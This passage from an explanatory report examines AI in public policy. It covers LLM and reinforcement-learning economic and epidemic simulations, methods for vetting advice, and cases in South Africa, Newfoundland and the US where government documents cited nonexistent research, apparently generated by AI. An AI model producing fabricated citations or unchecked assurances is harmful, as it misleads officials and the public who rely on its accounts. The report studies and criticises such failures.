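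The final rule resembled pay by share, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won 66 per cent of votes against the equal split, 61 per cent against pay by coins and 54.5 per cent against pay by share. When starting coins were most unequal, it won 47 per cent against pay by share, which was not a reliable lead. It won 62 per cent against human referees, whom the researchers had trained for about an hour and paid for each vote they won.

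Koster and colleagues also trained a version on simulated players that learned to maximise their own earnings, like the workers in the tax simulation. With unequal starting coins, this version paid out mainly to the three poorer players. When real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, and 57 per cent of participants overall preferred the version trained on human data. With equal starting coins, the two versions did about equally well. Self-interested simulated players were therefore a good guide only when starting coins were equal, and the researchers needed tests with real people to discover this.

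These votes are better evidence than a poll, because people had played ten rounds under each rule and could earn money under the winning rule. But Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly. They reject "AI government" and want elected representatives to decide whether to carry out any policy the method produces.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas argued that patterns measured under an old policy may not hold after it changes, because people adapt to the new policy. Economists call this the Lucas critique, and Cartwright also uses the argument.

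Suppose 5 per cent of a city's taxpayers pay late each year. The city starts to waive late penalties every December, and estimates the cost by assuming that 5 per cent will still pay late. Once people expect the waiver, more of them will pay late because they won't be penalised. Records from before the waiver can't show how many more. Something similar may have happened with Kenya's contract teachers, who had less reason to fear losing their jobs once the government had made 18,000 others permanent.

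Zheng and colleagues say that their method does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because the simulated workers learn new behaviour whenever the taxes change. That is an advantage over a model with fixed habits, but the workers can learn only the responses that the simulation allows. They can move income from one year to another, but they can't hide it. Suppose that rich workers in the invented economy above hide enough income to keep equality at 0.6 instead of 0.7. The tax then scores 0.6 × 800 = 480, which is 4 per cent lower than the 500 without any tax, instead of 12 per cent higher.

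*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same objection and adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on which goal is chosen. The simulation's results support the second point. The Saez formula always scored higher on the weighted average than a schedule based on American federal taxes, but it often scored lower on equality times productivity.

Imitating real people, as Koster and colleagues did, is also open to the Lucas critique, but in another way. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include researchers from both projects, point out that designers need to know how people will behave under the new rule, but can only record how they behave under earlier ones. One answer is to try a rule, record how people respond, improve the rule and repeat. In the investment game, about seven such rounds turned a random rule into one more popular than strong rules designed by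 people. Seven rounds are practical when a game takes half an hour, but seven rounds of pension reform could take decades. People who know that their behaviour will shape the next rule may also act differently to get a rule they like.

### Simulations with language models since 2025

Newer projects use LLMs as the planner, the population or both. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 simulated workers written personalities and earning power based on American census data. One was an entrepreneur who felt that higher taxes punish success. Each worker chose its weekly hours, and another LLM set the taxes. Its taxes scored 93 per cent higher on social welfare than the actual federal rates, and a search through similar tax schedules found one that scored 114 per cent higher.

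Part of this gain may come from how the researchers measured welfare. They lowered workers' scores for dissatisfaction with their taxes, and set the penalty high enough that a mismatch of one tax bracket halved a worker's score. Removing the penalty would double that worker's score even if nobody earned more.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner, and suggest that this eases the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. In one run with three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. Elections add a political response that the earlier tax simulation lacked, but the workers still can't evade tax.

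Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) used much more real data in *Economic World Model*. They trained simulated households on American survey data to adjust their spending and working hours as people do, and tuned the rest of the model to national statistics. The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 per cent of actual output, consumption and capital, but it did not predict the contraction of 2020.

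An LLM then proposed taxes, tested them in the economic model and chose the ones with the best results. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.9 per cent higher than when the same LLM set taxes without the model, and 10.3 per cent higher in a version with a pandemic. But these gains were measured in the same economic model the LLM had used to choose the taxes, so any error that favoured a policy would have made the LLM more likely to choose it and also inflated its measured benefit.

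The GDP gain came with a 13 per cent rise in hours worked, and the model predicts changes in hours worst. For individual households, its typical error was 94 per cent of the standard deviation of the actual changes, only slightly better than predicting the average change for everyone. Such errors can cancel out in a national total. However, the simulated households' rules for spending and working come from data for 2014 to 2018 and stay the same when taxes change, which is the assumption Lucas warned about.

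The recommendation also depended on the goal. When Mi and colleagues changed the goal from GDP to social welfare, the LLM with the model chose higher taxes, and simulated GDP was 11 per cent lower than without the model.

Simulated people may also fail to use the options they have. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 LLM agents in a simulated Nepali tourist town, where business owners could change prices and wages. Multiplying tourist arrivals by twelve raised business revenue 4.6-fold, but wages hardly moved and owners changed only 0.3 per cent of prices. The researchers also gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. Nearly two simulated weeks later, the agents had spent only 3 to 4 per cent of the money. Human households typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall, though usually over a longer period. A ministry that tested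 cash payments in this town might conclude that they do nothing for local shops. Switching to a different LLM changed every outcome the researchers measured.

Some searches do not model people's responses at all. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of policies against harms from AI, such as political manipulation. Their 31 possible measures allow more than two billion combinations. For each combination the program considers, an LLM rewrites a short story about the harm as if the policies were in force, and a model aligned with the public's ratings scores how severe and widespread the harm now seems. The program also accounts for estimated costs and public support. Barnett and colleagues offer the results as a starting point for deliberation and say that the scores reflect perceived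 rather than actual harm reduction. An official who took the winning combination as proven would be relying on how convincing the stories were.

### A mayor in a simulated epidemic

*AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) tested whether an LLM makes better decisions when given an explicit account of cause and effect. GPT-5 nano, a small model from OpenAI, played the mayor of a city of one million people. Each week it saw recent case numbers and a few past decisions, forecast the next week's cases, and set business restrictions between 0 (fully open) and 1 (fully closed).

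At first, each infected person infects two others on average. Full closure cuts transmission by 80 per cent, so restrictions of about 0.63, where 1 is full closure, are enough to stop early growth. In one version of the city, only the mayor's restrictions change how people behave. In the other, people also become more careful as cases rise, and at 2,000 cases a day this caution alone halves transmission.

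Some mayors received an extra paragraph explaining that infections lead to more infections, that growing immunity slows the spread, and that restrictions reduce future cases. For the second city, it added that people relax again when cases fall.

In the first city, the paragraph led the mayor to act earlier and more firmly, and cut total cases over the year by about a third. Averaging the decisions of ten mayors without the paragraph raised total cases by about a third compared with a single mayor, but when the mayors had the paragraph, cases fell by about half. In the second city, public caution kept cases lower whatever the mayor did, but the paragraph again led to earlier and stricter action.

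The paragraph helped the mayor in a simulation built to work exactly as the paragraph described, but a real mayor's advisers may disagree about how the public will react. Its statement that stronger shutdowns mean fewer infections may also simply have encouraged stricter decisions. The main comparison measured cases, forecast errors and reductions in transmission, but not the cost of closing businesses, although the mayor was instructed to balance health against the economy. We therefore can't tell whether the paragraph improved the mayor's decisions or only made them more cautious.

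### Responses outside the model

The table lists the main responses that people could make in four of these model worlds, with examples of responses that were impossible.

| Model world | Possible responses | Impossible responses |
|---|---|---|
| Tax simulation (Zheng and colleagues) | Work less, trade, move income between years | Hide income, lobby for lower rates, appeal against a tax bill |
| Investment game (Koster and colleagues) | Keep coins, vote for a rule | Hide coins from the rule, challenge a payout |
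| LLM workers (Karten and colleagues) | Change working hours, vote for a planner | Hide income, learn new skills, go to court |
| Epidemic (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan) | Become more careful (second city only) | Open a business illegally, sue over a closure |

In all four worlds, the implementer is also assumed to carry out the policy perfectly. The tax office never loses a file, and the city always has enough inspectors to enforce a closure. The Kenyan ministry, by contrast, paid its contract teachers months late.

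Researchers could add evasion or late payments to a simulation, but they would first have to know that these responses matter and how common they are. Knowing this requires local knowledge that official records often leave out.

### Planning for emergencies at a university

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University worked with a university's emergency preparedness team for about 16 months to build a simulation for the team to use. The team usually based its plans on the previous year's plans and its own reports on what had gone wrong. It knew about crowd simulations but had not used them because it doubted that they captured the details of its situation.

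The researchers and the team chose to simulate a graduation ceremony. Over five rounds of design, the simulation grew to 13,000 LLM agents that moved through the crowd and passed on information in various emergencies. In each round the team gave feedback, and the researchers checked the simulation against real data.

Li and colleagues found it helpful to begin with scenarios that officials could check against reality. Even flawed early versions were useful, because they prompted officials to explain roles and relationships they had never needed to spell out. By the end, the team trusted the simulation and had used it to train volunteers, revise evacuation procedures and plan infrastructure.

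These results concern adoption. Li and colleagues describe how the simulation became trusted and useful. They do not present it as a forecasting tool or claim that it made evacuations faster or safer. The team had seen parts of the simulation match real events, which gave it better grounds for trust than a well-written memo would have. But a simulation that reproduces an ordinary graduation crowd could still be wrong about how that crowd would behave during a shooting.

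Real emergencies are too rare to show quickly whether the new plans are better, and staging one would be unethical. Drills could provide some evidence. The university could randomly assign volunteers to the old or new training, then compare how quickly each group clears a hall and how often it sends people to the wrong exit.

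## AI-written advice in government documents

The university's emergency team knew which parts of its planning came from an AI simulation, but readers of a government report usually can't tell whether a model wrote any of it unless something goes wrong. Three documents from 2025 and 2026 cited research that does not seem to exist: a national AI policy in South Africa, a health staffing plan in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, and new rules for American grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. The consulting firm that wrote the Canadian plan admitted using AI for some of its citations. In the other two cases AI use is only suspected, and nobody has shown that a model proposed any of the three policies.

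### South Africa's draft AI policy

On 10 April 2026 the South African government published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. African Insider reports that the draft proposed several new bodies, including an AI Ethics Board and an AI Safety Institute. According to Nozulela (2026), the Cabinet had approved the draft on 25 March and 1 April.

The department and the Cabinet both missed the fictitious sources. According to *Malatsi withdraws SA’s draft national AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026), the news site News24 reported that several of the academic journals in the reference list did not exist. The chair of Parliament's communications committee called on the minister, Solly Malatsi, to withdraw the draft. Malatsi withdrew it on 26 April, after his department had confirmed the problem, and promised to hold those responsible to account. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026),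 at least 10 per cent of the academic references were fictitious.

Malatsi said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* notes that he offered this as a likely cause, not an established one. DLA Piper treats the false references as a sign that AI tools generated the draft, but an official could also have written the whole policy and asked a model only for references.

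Malatsi withdrew the draft, so nobody learned whether its proposals would have worked. An AI Safety Institute in South Africa would have needed staff who could test AI systems and some way to make companies cooperate. Even if every reference in the draft had been correct, that would not have shown that the institute could get either.

### Deloitte's staffing plan for Newfoundland

In May 2025 Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page Health Human Resources Plan, for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. The province was short of nurses and doctors, and CTV News reports that the plan was supposed to guide ten years of hiring. Deloitte's advice included recommendations on recruitment, retention pay and virtual care.

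That November, a reporter at The Independent, a local news site, found at least four citations to papers that did not seem to exist. *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* describes how he searched for the papers and contacted researchers whom Deloitte had named as authors. One citation linked to an article on a different subject.

Deloitte cited two of the missing papers to support claims about cost. It cited the first for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training replacements. Martha MacLeod, named as a co-author, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Deloitte cited the second for the claim that hiring locally is usually the most cost-effective strategy. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author, said that the paper does not exist and that she had worked with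 only three of her six supposed co-authors.

Deloitte then admitted that AI was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations" but said that AI had not written the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm stood by its recommendations and said that correcting the citations would not affect the findings.

That defence is reasonable for some of the claims. Deloitte cited one of the missing papers to show that the pandemic had increased respiratory therapists' workload and stress, which few people would doubt. The claim about retention pay is different, because it could easily be false. Suppose a hospital pays 100 nurses $5,000 each to stay, and replacing a nurse costs $50,000. If the $500,000 in bonuses keeps 15 nurses who would otherwise have left, the hospital avoids $750,000 in replacement costs. If it keeps only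 five, the hospital avoids $250,000 and loses money overall. The rest of the bonuses go to nurses who would have stayed anyway, much as many of the migration loans in Bangladesh went to men who would have migrated anyway. A good cost-effectiveness study would estimate how many nurses the bonuses kept, but MacLeod says her team never did that kind of study.

Deloitte may have had other evidence. An author may keep a recommendation after losing a citation for it because other research supports it, or because the author chose the recommendation first and looked for support afterwards. The province could not tell from the firm's statement which was the case. Even with a real study of local hiring, the province would have needed to check whether enough nurses lived near its hospitals and wanted the jobs.

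The provincial health department told VOCM, a local broadcaster, that Deloitte would have to review every citation and report back. The premier's office had recently said it was not prioritising a review of the government's AI policies, but after the story came out, it asked officials to consider what guidelines could prevent a repeat. This was the province's second such embarrassment in a few months, after false citations turned up in a major report on education.

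Deloitte had just faced the same problem in Australia. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report on the welfare system that cited nonexistent papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A researcher spotted the errors, and Deloitte's Australian firm partially refunded the government. The firm disclosed in a revised version that it had used an AI system, and again said that the changes did not affect its recommendations.

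### American grants to prevent teenage pregnancy

The American case is the best documented because it went to court. Congress funds local programmes to reduce teenage pregnancy, with $101 million for 2026. It reserves about three-quarters of the grant money for repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications under new rules that required programmes to promote abstinence and teach "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later it began cancelling existing grants, saying they no longer fitted its priorities. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reports that HHS cancelled 53 of the 67 grants.

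Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. Their brief, Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion* (2026), challenges a claim that HHS made in its notices to applicants, that girls who learn body literacy are "much more likely to remain abstinent". Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked up the seven articles that HHS had cited on the subject:

- She found no trace of two of them, which appeared to be made up.
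- Three were not in the journals that HHS named, though other journals had published articles with similar titles.
- She did not challenge the remaining two.

Even if HHS meant the similarly titled articles, they did not support its claims. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes two of them. One, cited in a passage about teenagers' sexual decisions, was a study of infection rates among adults with several partners. The other, cited for the claim about abstinence, was a review of family planning methods based on tracking fertility. A careless checker might have searched for the titles and been reassured, since seeing the problem required reading the articles.

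On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that such references are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred AI use from the pattern of errors. HHS had not admitted it, and the plaintiffs had not proved it.

The citations were also a small part of the case, and the policy would probably have faced legal problems even if they had been accurate. Cooper found the new rules probably unlawful for several other reasons. HHS had not defined important terms, such as what it means to "normalise" teenage sexual activity. It had given no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere and had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach.

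It also had a problem with the second of the six conditions, that the effect occurred somewhere. HHS acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". According to evidence before the court that HHS did not dispute, no existing programme both centred on body literacy and met the other new requirements. There was therefore no proven programme to repeat, although Congress had reserved most of the money for that purpose.

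HHS had tried to impose some of the same rules in July 2025, and another judge had struck them down that October, partly because HHS gave no reasons for them. This suggests that officials had settled on much of the policy before anyone wrote the footnotes. If HHS did use AI, it may have used it to find support for a decision it had already made.

Cooper blocked the new rules while the case continues. He did not restore the cancelled grants because he was unsure whether his court had the power to. In September the plaintiffs asked the court to have the money held, and HHS responded, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings.

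The cancellations also interrupted research that could have helped later officials learn what works. King County, in Washington state, had spent three years testing a programme for young men in the legal and child welfare systems. The county told the court that most of this work would be wasted without further funding.

### Checking claims against policy reports

The first condition is that the source exists and contains the finding that the recommendation attributes to it. The research organisation RAND has tested whether LLMs can check the second part. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) wrote claims about research reports and asked models to judge how faithful each claim was to its source.

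The models had to choose among six categories of truthfulness instead of two, true and false. The researchers wanted to see how models handle unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions, which are common in policy writing. For example, the claim that payment by results raised scores in three cases out of four uses real numbers from the evaluation of American tutoring contracts, but the evaluation didn't test whether payment by results caused the gains. A checker who can answer only "true" or "false" has no good way to record that problem.

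The systems chose the right category out of six between 48 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing. A model that labelled a partly inaccurate claim "unsupported" would be marked wrong, but its answer would still alert an official to a problem. The error rate therefore doesn't show how often the models accepted false claims. A more useful figure for officials would be the share of unsupported claims that a model approved.

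RAND describes the results as preliminary and the systems as baseline versions, and it recommends trying newer reasoning models. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026. RAND also tried using AI to write the test claims, but the AI did poorly on complex ones and people had to correct much of its work, so extending the test to other subjects takes a lot of human work.

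### Why false citations are the errors that come to light

In all three cases, journalists and opposing lawyers from outside the body that published the document found the false citations, using little more than a search engine and a few emails. Nobody can find a missing support factor that way. In Bangladesh, it took surveys and several years to establish that the nutrition project had achieved little, and evaluators still disagreed about why.

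Scandals are a misleading guide to which errors are common. Suppose governments publish 1,000 reports written with AI. Fifty cite a study that doesn't exist, and 300 recommend a policy that depends on something the place lacks (a missing support factor). If outsiders catch half of the false citations but only 1% of the missing support factors, the public would hear about 25 reports with false citations and three with missing support factors. False citations would look like the main problem, even though missing support factors are six times as common.

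How often this happens is unknown, and three cases are too few to estimate it. The cases also don't show whether AI has made government documents less reliable overall, because human authors make mistakes with references too. To find out, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of documents from before and after LLMs came into wide use. The sample would need to include internal memos, which journalists and opposing lawyers seldom see.

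Whoever cited a nonexistent paper for a finding can't have read it, so an overseer who discovers a false citation has good reason to doubt that the authors checked harder things, such as whether a hospital could find local nurses. But correct citations don't show that those things were checked. A model that cited only real papers, and described them correctly, would have avoided all of these errors and could still have recommended a bonus that kept too few nurses to pay for itself.

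None of the three cases shows a well-founded recommendation failing in a new institution. South Africa withdrew its policy before adopting it, and a court blocked the American rules before HHS could award grants under them. In Newfoundland, the dispute was about Deloitte's references, not whether its advice helped hospitals hire or keep staff.

### AI advice that governments acted on

The Trump administration came closer to carrying out an AI's advice when it cut about $100 million from humanities programmes in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to end. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon criticised this use of AI and blocked the cuts. She found that the cuts were unconstitutional and that the project's officials had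 no authority to direct them.

The court had to decide whether the cuts were legal, not whether they achieved what the administration wanted. Even a study of the cuts' results would reveal little about AI advice on schools or clinics, because an agency can end a grant by sending a letter, while a new way of teaching depends on thousands of teachers changing what they do.

Other evidence is also indirect. The university's simulation has no measured effect on evacuations, and the Kenyan trial measured results for small business owners, not for a government. The trial planned in Sri Lanka will test whether officials use research, but not whether the resulting policies work.

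None of these cases includes a measured result for a policy that an AI proposed and a government adopted. This serious gap in the evidence covers successes as well as failures. An official who gets a good idea from a chatbot will probably write it up as her own. If the policy works, nobody will have a reason to ask where the idea came from. Britain's Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents, so even a researcher with full access to its files might struggle to find such a policy. The lack of known successes is therefore weak evidence that AI advice fails.

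Some agencies could start to fill this gap cheaply. A tax office could send randomly chosen taxpayers either a reminder letter written by its staff or one written by a model. If about half of taxpayers normally pay on time, the office would need roughly 20,000 people per letter to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 percentage points, the average effect of a nudge in the American government trials. One pair of letters would reveal little about AI advice in general, but a few dozen pairs would show whether the model's letters tend to do better. For a school reform or a hospital staffing plan, the agency would have to record which proposals came from a model before anyone knew the results, then wait years until it had enough results to compare.

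## What evidence to require before acting on AI policy advice

Without measured results from policies that an AI proposed and a government adopted, an official can't judge such advice by its track record. She can still check whether the six conditions hold, and each needs a different check:

1. **Real sources.** Open every cited document and find the passage that supports the claim.
2. **An effect somewhere.** Grade the evidence that the policy caused the result.
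3. **A mechanism that can operate here.** Write it out as steps, and mark the assumption behind each.
4. **Support factors.** Have people who work in the place test those assumptions.
5. **The implementer.** Run a pilot with the organisation that will do the work.
6. **Scale.** Widen the policy in stages, with stopping rules set beforehand.

The list runs roughly from cheap to expensive. Opening the sources may take an afternoon, while a pilot can take a year, so finding a problem early can save a lot of money.

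### Sources and causal evidence

*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) says that staff must always check the citations in a model's output. Few officials would disagree after the fabricated citations in South Africa and Newfoundland.

Even accurate citations don't guarantee a correct answer. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) gave a small model 600 tasks about organisational rules, such as deciding whether a rule allowed an action. In one version of their system, every citation pointed to a document the system had retrieved, but the model made the right decision only 54 per cent of the time. The rules were simplified samples and the model was small, so this figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

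An official grading causal evidence should first check what the researchers compared. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its manual on evaluation, calls for a comparison group similar to the people who got the policy, and an effect large enough to stand out from chance variation. The official should also ask who ran the programme, how many people took part, and whether the comparison isolates the effect of what she is about to buy. The evaluation of American tutoring contracts did not isolate the effect of payment by results.

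*Designing evaluations to provide evidence to inform action in new settings* (Davey, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) argues that few policy decisions, if any, should rest on a single study.

### Mechanism mapping

Williams (2017), in *External validity and policy adaptation*, offers a procedure for finding the assumptions that a policy depends on. It has five steps:

1. Write the policy's mechanism as a chain, from money and staff through activities to the final result.
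2. Under each link, write what must be true of a place for that link to hold.
3. Under each assumption, write what the new place is actually like.
4. Where the two differ, change the policy.
5. Repeat the exercise for the changed policy, in more detail, until every major part of the design fits.

Williams demonstrates the method on the Bangladesh nutrition project. His map has one mismatch. The project required mothers to control the household's food, and in rural Bangladesh they did not. The obvious change is to teach husbands and mothers-in-law as well, through home visits, but this assumes that the project can reach the homes, hire suitable visitors and pay them, and that the mothers-in-law will trust the advice. The fifth step is meant to identify these new assumptions.

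Williams's map lists training in Bangladesh as adequate, even though the World Bank's evaluators had met village workers who could not read a growth chart. Williams says he simplified the case, but a planner who relied on this map might have sent the same poorly trained workers on home visits. Readers can't tell from the map alone which entries are wrong, so each entry should name the document or person it came from.

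Here is a map for the invented city that wants to tie 40 per cent of its tutoring firms' pay to reading scores.

| Step in the mechanism | Assumption | How the city can check |
|---|---|---|
| Firms accept the contract | They can afford to wait for part of their pay | Ask local firms, including those that don't plan to bid |
| Managers improve the tutoring | The contract lets them change tutors, lessons or timetables | Read the draft contract |
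| Struggling pupils get more or better tutoring | There are tutors to hire, and pupils can attend | Count applicants for recent tutoring jobs; look at after-school attendance |
| Pupils read better | The lessons cover what these pupils haven't learned | Test a sample of pupils and compare the results with the lesson plans |
| The city pays for real gains | Staff can match test scores to tutoring registers | Try it with last year's records |

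An LLM could draft the first two columns in minutes. The *Magenta Book* suggests a similar use of AI, to identify a wider range of possible outcomes, including unintended ones. People have to fill in the last column. Ascher argues that agencies should not use a model's output when checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. By that standard, an agency should not use a model's assurance that the city has enough tutors, because checking it means counting the tutors. The model's output can still be useful for identifying the supply of tutors as something to check.

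Anyone who changes a policy to fit a place has to decide what to keep. Davey and colleagues distinguish fidelity of form, keeping the content the same, from fidelity of function, preserving the way the policy produces its result. In Haryana, Pratham gave its teaching method a separate hour, which changed the form but kept the function. Davey and colleagues admit that the function can be hard to identify. Each change also takes the policy further from the version that succeeded in a trial. Williams describes this as a trade-off between the strength and relevance of evidence from elsewhere, on one side, and the policymaker's knowledge of the local context, on the other.

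### The generalisability framework

Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster of J-PAL set out a similar procedure in *The Generalizability Puzzle*. It asks four questions:

1. What is the theory behind the programme, broken into steps?
2. Do the local conditions hold for that theory to apply?
3. How strong is the evidence for the general behaviour that the programme relies on?
4. What is the evidence that the local organisation can carry it out well?

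They applied it when Rwanda's government asked about a Kenyan programme against HIV. In Kenya, eighth-graders had watched a ten-minute video and seen statistics showing that older men were more likely to have HIV. Over the next year, the number of girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60 per cent.

The theory was that girls weigh the benefits of a relationship against its risks. An older man can better support a girl financially if she gets pregnant. If she doesn't know that he is also more likely to be infected, she underestimates the risk, and seeing the statistics corrects her mistake. This works only in places where relationships with older men are common, older men have higher infection rates, and girls don't already know that they do.

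Public data confirmed the first two facts for Rwanda. There was no data on what girls believed, so a J-PAL team and the Rwanda Biomedical Center spent two weeks collecting some. Most girls already knew that older men were more likely to have HIV, but they overestimated the risk from men of every age. About 42 per cent of them thought more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV. The true rate for men aged 25 to 29 was 1.7 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the Kenyan district.

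Accurate statistics could therefore have made unprotected sex seem safer to Rwandan girls and led more of them to have it. J-PAL stopped at the second question and suggested looking for other ways to reduce teenage pregnancy. Bates and Glennerster concede that the programme might still have worked in Rwanda, since nobody knows exactly why it worked so well in Kenya. But J-PAL had found a serious risk by asking simple questions for two weeks, without running a new trial. Even an AI model with access to every published study would have lacked the deciding fact, because nobody had collected it before then.

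Answering the third question can strengthen thin evidence. In rural India, a charity gave parents lentils at each vaccination visit and a set of plates at the end, and 39 per cent of children completed the schedule, compared with 6 per cent in other villages. No other trial had tested incentives for vaccination, but more than half a dozen trials in five countries had found that a small price cut sharply increases demand for preventive health products, which suggests that small costs put parents off elsewhere too.

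The fourth question then needs a local answer. Electronic payments looked practical in Karachi and the Indian state of Haryana, but few people in poor rural parts of Sierra Leone used mobile money. The plan there was to test whether clinics could hand out food without disrupting vaccinations. Bates and Glennerster rightly say that a failure at this stage would not show that parents respond differently in Sierra Leone, but the government would still have a policy that didn't work.

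### What local staff can check

The *Magenta Book* recommends working out a policy's mechanism with the people who will run it and the people it is meant to help. It also suggests listing all the reasons each step might not happen. Listing these reasons is especially useful with AI advice, because a fluent plan makes it easy to imagine success.

Specific questions work better than general ones. A head teacher will probably say yes if the city asks whether tutoring would help. But if the city asks how many pupils stayed for the last after-school programme and why the others went home, it may learn that they had to catch the last bus at half past three.

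Local staff have their own interests. A head teacher who wants free tutors may overstate attendance, and a firm that wants the contract may overstate how many tutors it can find. The city should put the same question to people who would gain from different answers, and check their replies against records where it can. Staff may also be wrong about things they have never seen, such as how a new contract would change a manager's behaviour, so the city needs a pilot to find those out.

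### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a policy costs 100 to roll out, in millions of dollars, say. It brings benefits worth 180 if it works and nothing if it fails. The ministry thinks it has a 0.6 chance of working. If the ministry acts at once, it pays the 100 whatever happens, so the expected gain is

0.6 × 180 − 100 = 8.

Now suppose that a pilot costs 5 and always shows correctly whether the policy would work. The ministry rolls it out only if the pilot succeeds, and then gains 180 − 100 = 80. The expected gain is

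0.6 × 80 − 5 = 43.

The pilot adds 35 because it prevents a 0.4 chance of wasting 100, which is worth 40, and costs 5.

But suppose an outside body runs the pilot, with better managers and more supervision than the ministry has. Its pilot succeeds for 90 per cent of the policies that would work in the ministry's hands, and also for 50 per cent of those that would fail there. The calculation has four steps:

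- The chance that the policy would work and passes the pilot is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. This contributes 0.54 × 80 = 43.2.
- The chance that it would fail and passes anyway is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This contributes 0.20 × −100 = −20.
- If the policy doesn't pass, the ministry drops it and neither gains nor loses anything more.
- After the cost of the pilot, the expected gain is 43.2 − 20 − 5 = 18.2.

That is better than acting at once but worth less than half as much as the perfect pilot. After a successful pilot, the ministry should be only 73 per cent sure that the policy will work (0.54 ÷ 0.74).

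No real pilot is perfect, so a fairer comparison is with an imperfect one that the ministry runs itself. If it also passes 90 per cent of the good policies, but only 10 per cent of the bad ones, the expected gain is 43.2 − 4 − 5 = 34.2. This is 16 more than the expected gain from the outside body's pilot, for the same price, because the ministry learns about its own staff.

The 50 per cent is invented, and the real figure depends on the policy. It may be low for a deworming pill and, judging by the Kenyan trial, high for contract teachers.

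Even a pilot run by the organisation that will carry out the policy can be misleading. If a ministry uses its best office, or accepts free coaching that later offices won't get, it is in effect testing a different implementer.

### Widening in stages

Even a good pilot can't show what happens when a policy uses up the local supply of tutors or provokes a union. The *Magenta Book* describes an approach called Test and Learn, in which officials study the problem, design a solution with frontline staff and users, try it on a small scale, and only then decide whether to expand it. Repeatedly adjusting a policy this way does not replace evaluating the finished version, whose effects may change as it expands.

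Early stages are too small to measure effects well. Suppose schools' average reading scores differ by about 0.2 SD for reasons unrelated to tutoring. A comparison of five tutored schools with five others then has a standard error of about 0.13 SD, almost as large as the 0.15 SD effect a city might reasonably hope for. With forty schools in each group, the standard error falls to about 0.045 SD. The city should therefore judge the first stage mainly by how well the tutoring is delivered, and wait for a larger stage to judge its effect on reading scores.

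Its rules might look like this:

- **Ten schools, one term.** Stop and redesign the programme if eligible pupils fill fewer than 80 per cent of the seats, or if a fifth of the sessions have no tutor.
- **Eighty schools, one year, with forty chosen by lottery to start.** Stop if the gain in reading is below 0.05 SD.
- **Every school in one district.** Stop if firms have to hire tutors who would have failed the earlier selection test.

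The last stage concentrates the programme in one district because forty schools there could use up the supply of tutors, while forty scattered across a region may barely affect it.

The city should write these rules before it has any results, because a programme gains supporters as it expands. Officials moved towards national programmes for nutrition in Bangladesh and contract teachers in Kenya before anyone had thoroughly evaluated the smaller ones. The city should also leave enough time between stages. The *Magenta Book* says that introducing a policy to one group before another is informative only if the first group's results appear before the second group starts.

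### Forecasts on the record

Before each stage, the official should ask for a forecast of the effect and a range that has an 80 per cent chance of containing it. The forecast should give numbers, such as a gain of 0.10 to 0.20 SD from tutoring, because a promise that tutoring "will improve outcomes" is too vague to be proved wrong. She can ask several models, her own staff and whoever recommended the policy. Vivalt's tests suggest the models' forecasts will often be useful.

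Forecasts should cover the intermediate steps as well as the final result. If the adviser predicts that 85 per cent of seats will go to eligible pupils and only 50 per cent do, the city learns within weeks which assumption failed.

A standard way to score an 80 per cent range is to add its width to ten times the distance by which the result fell outside it. Lower scores are better. Suppose the adviser forecasts 0.10 to 0.20 SD, a head teacher forecasts 0.00 to 0.20, and the result is 0.06. The adviser scores 0.10 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.50. The head teacher does better, although her forecast is less precise, because the result fell inside her range and she scores only its width, 0.20. The rule penalises both false confidence and needlessly wide ranges.

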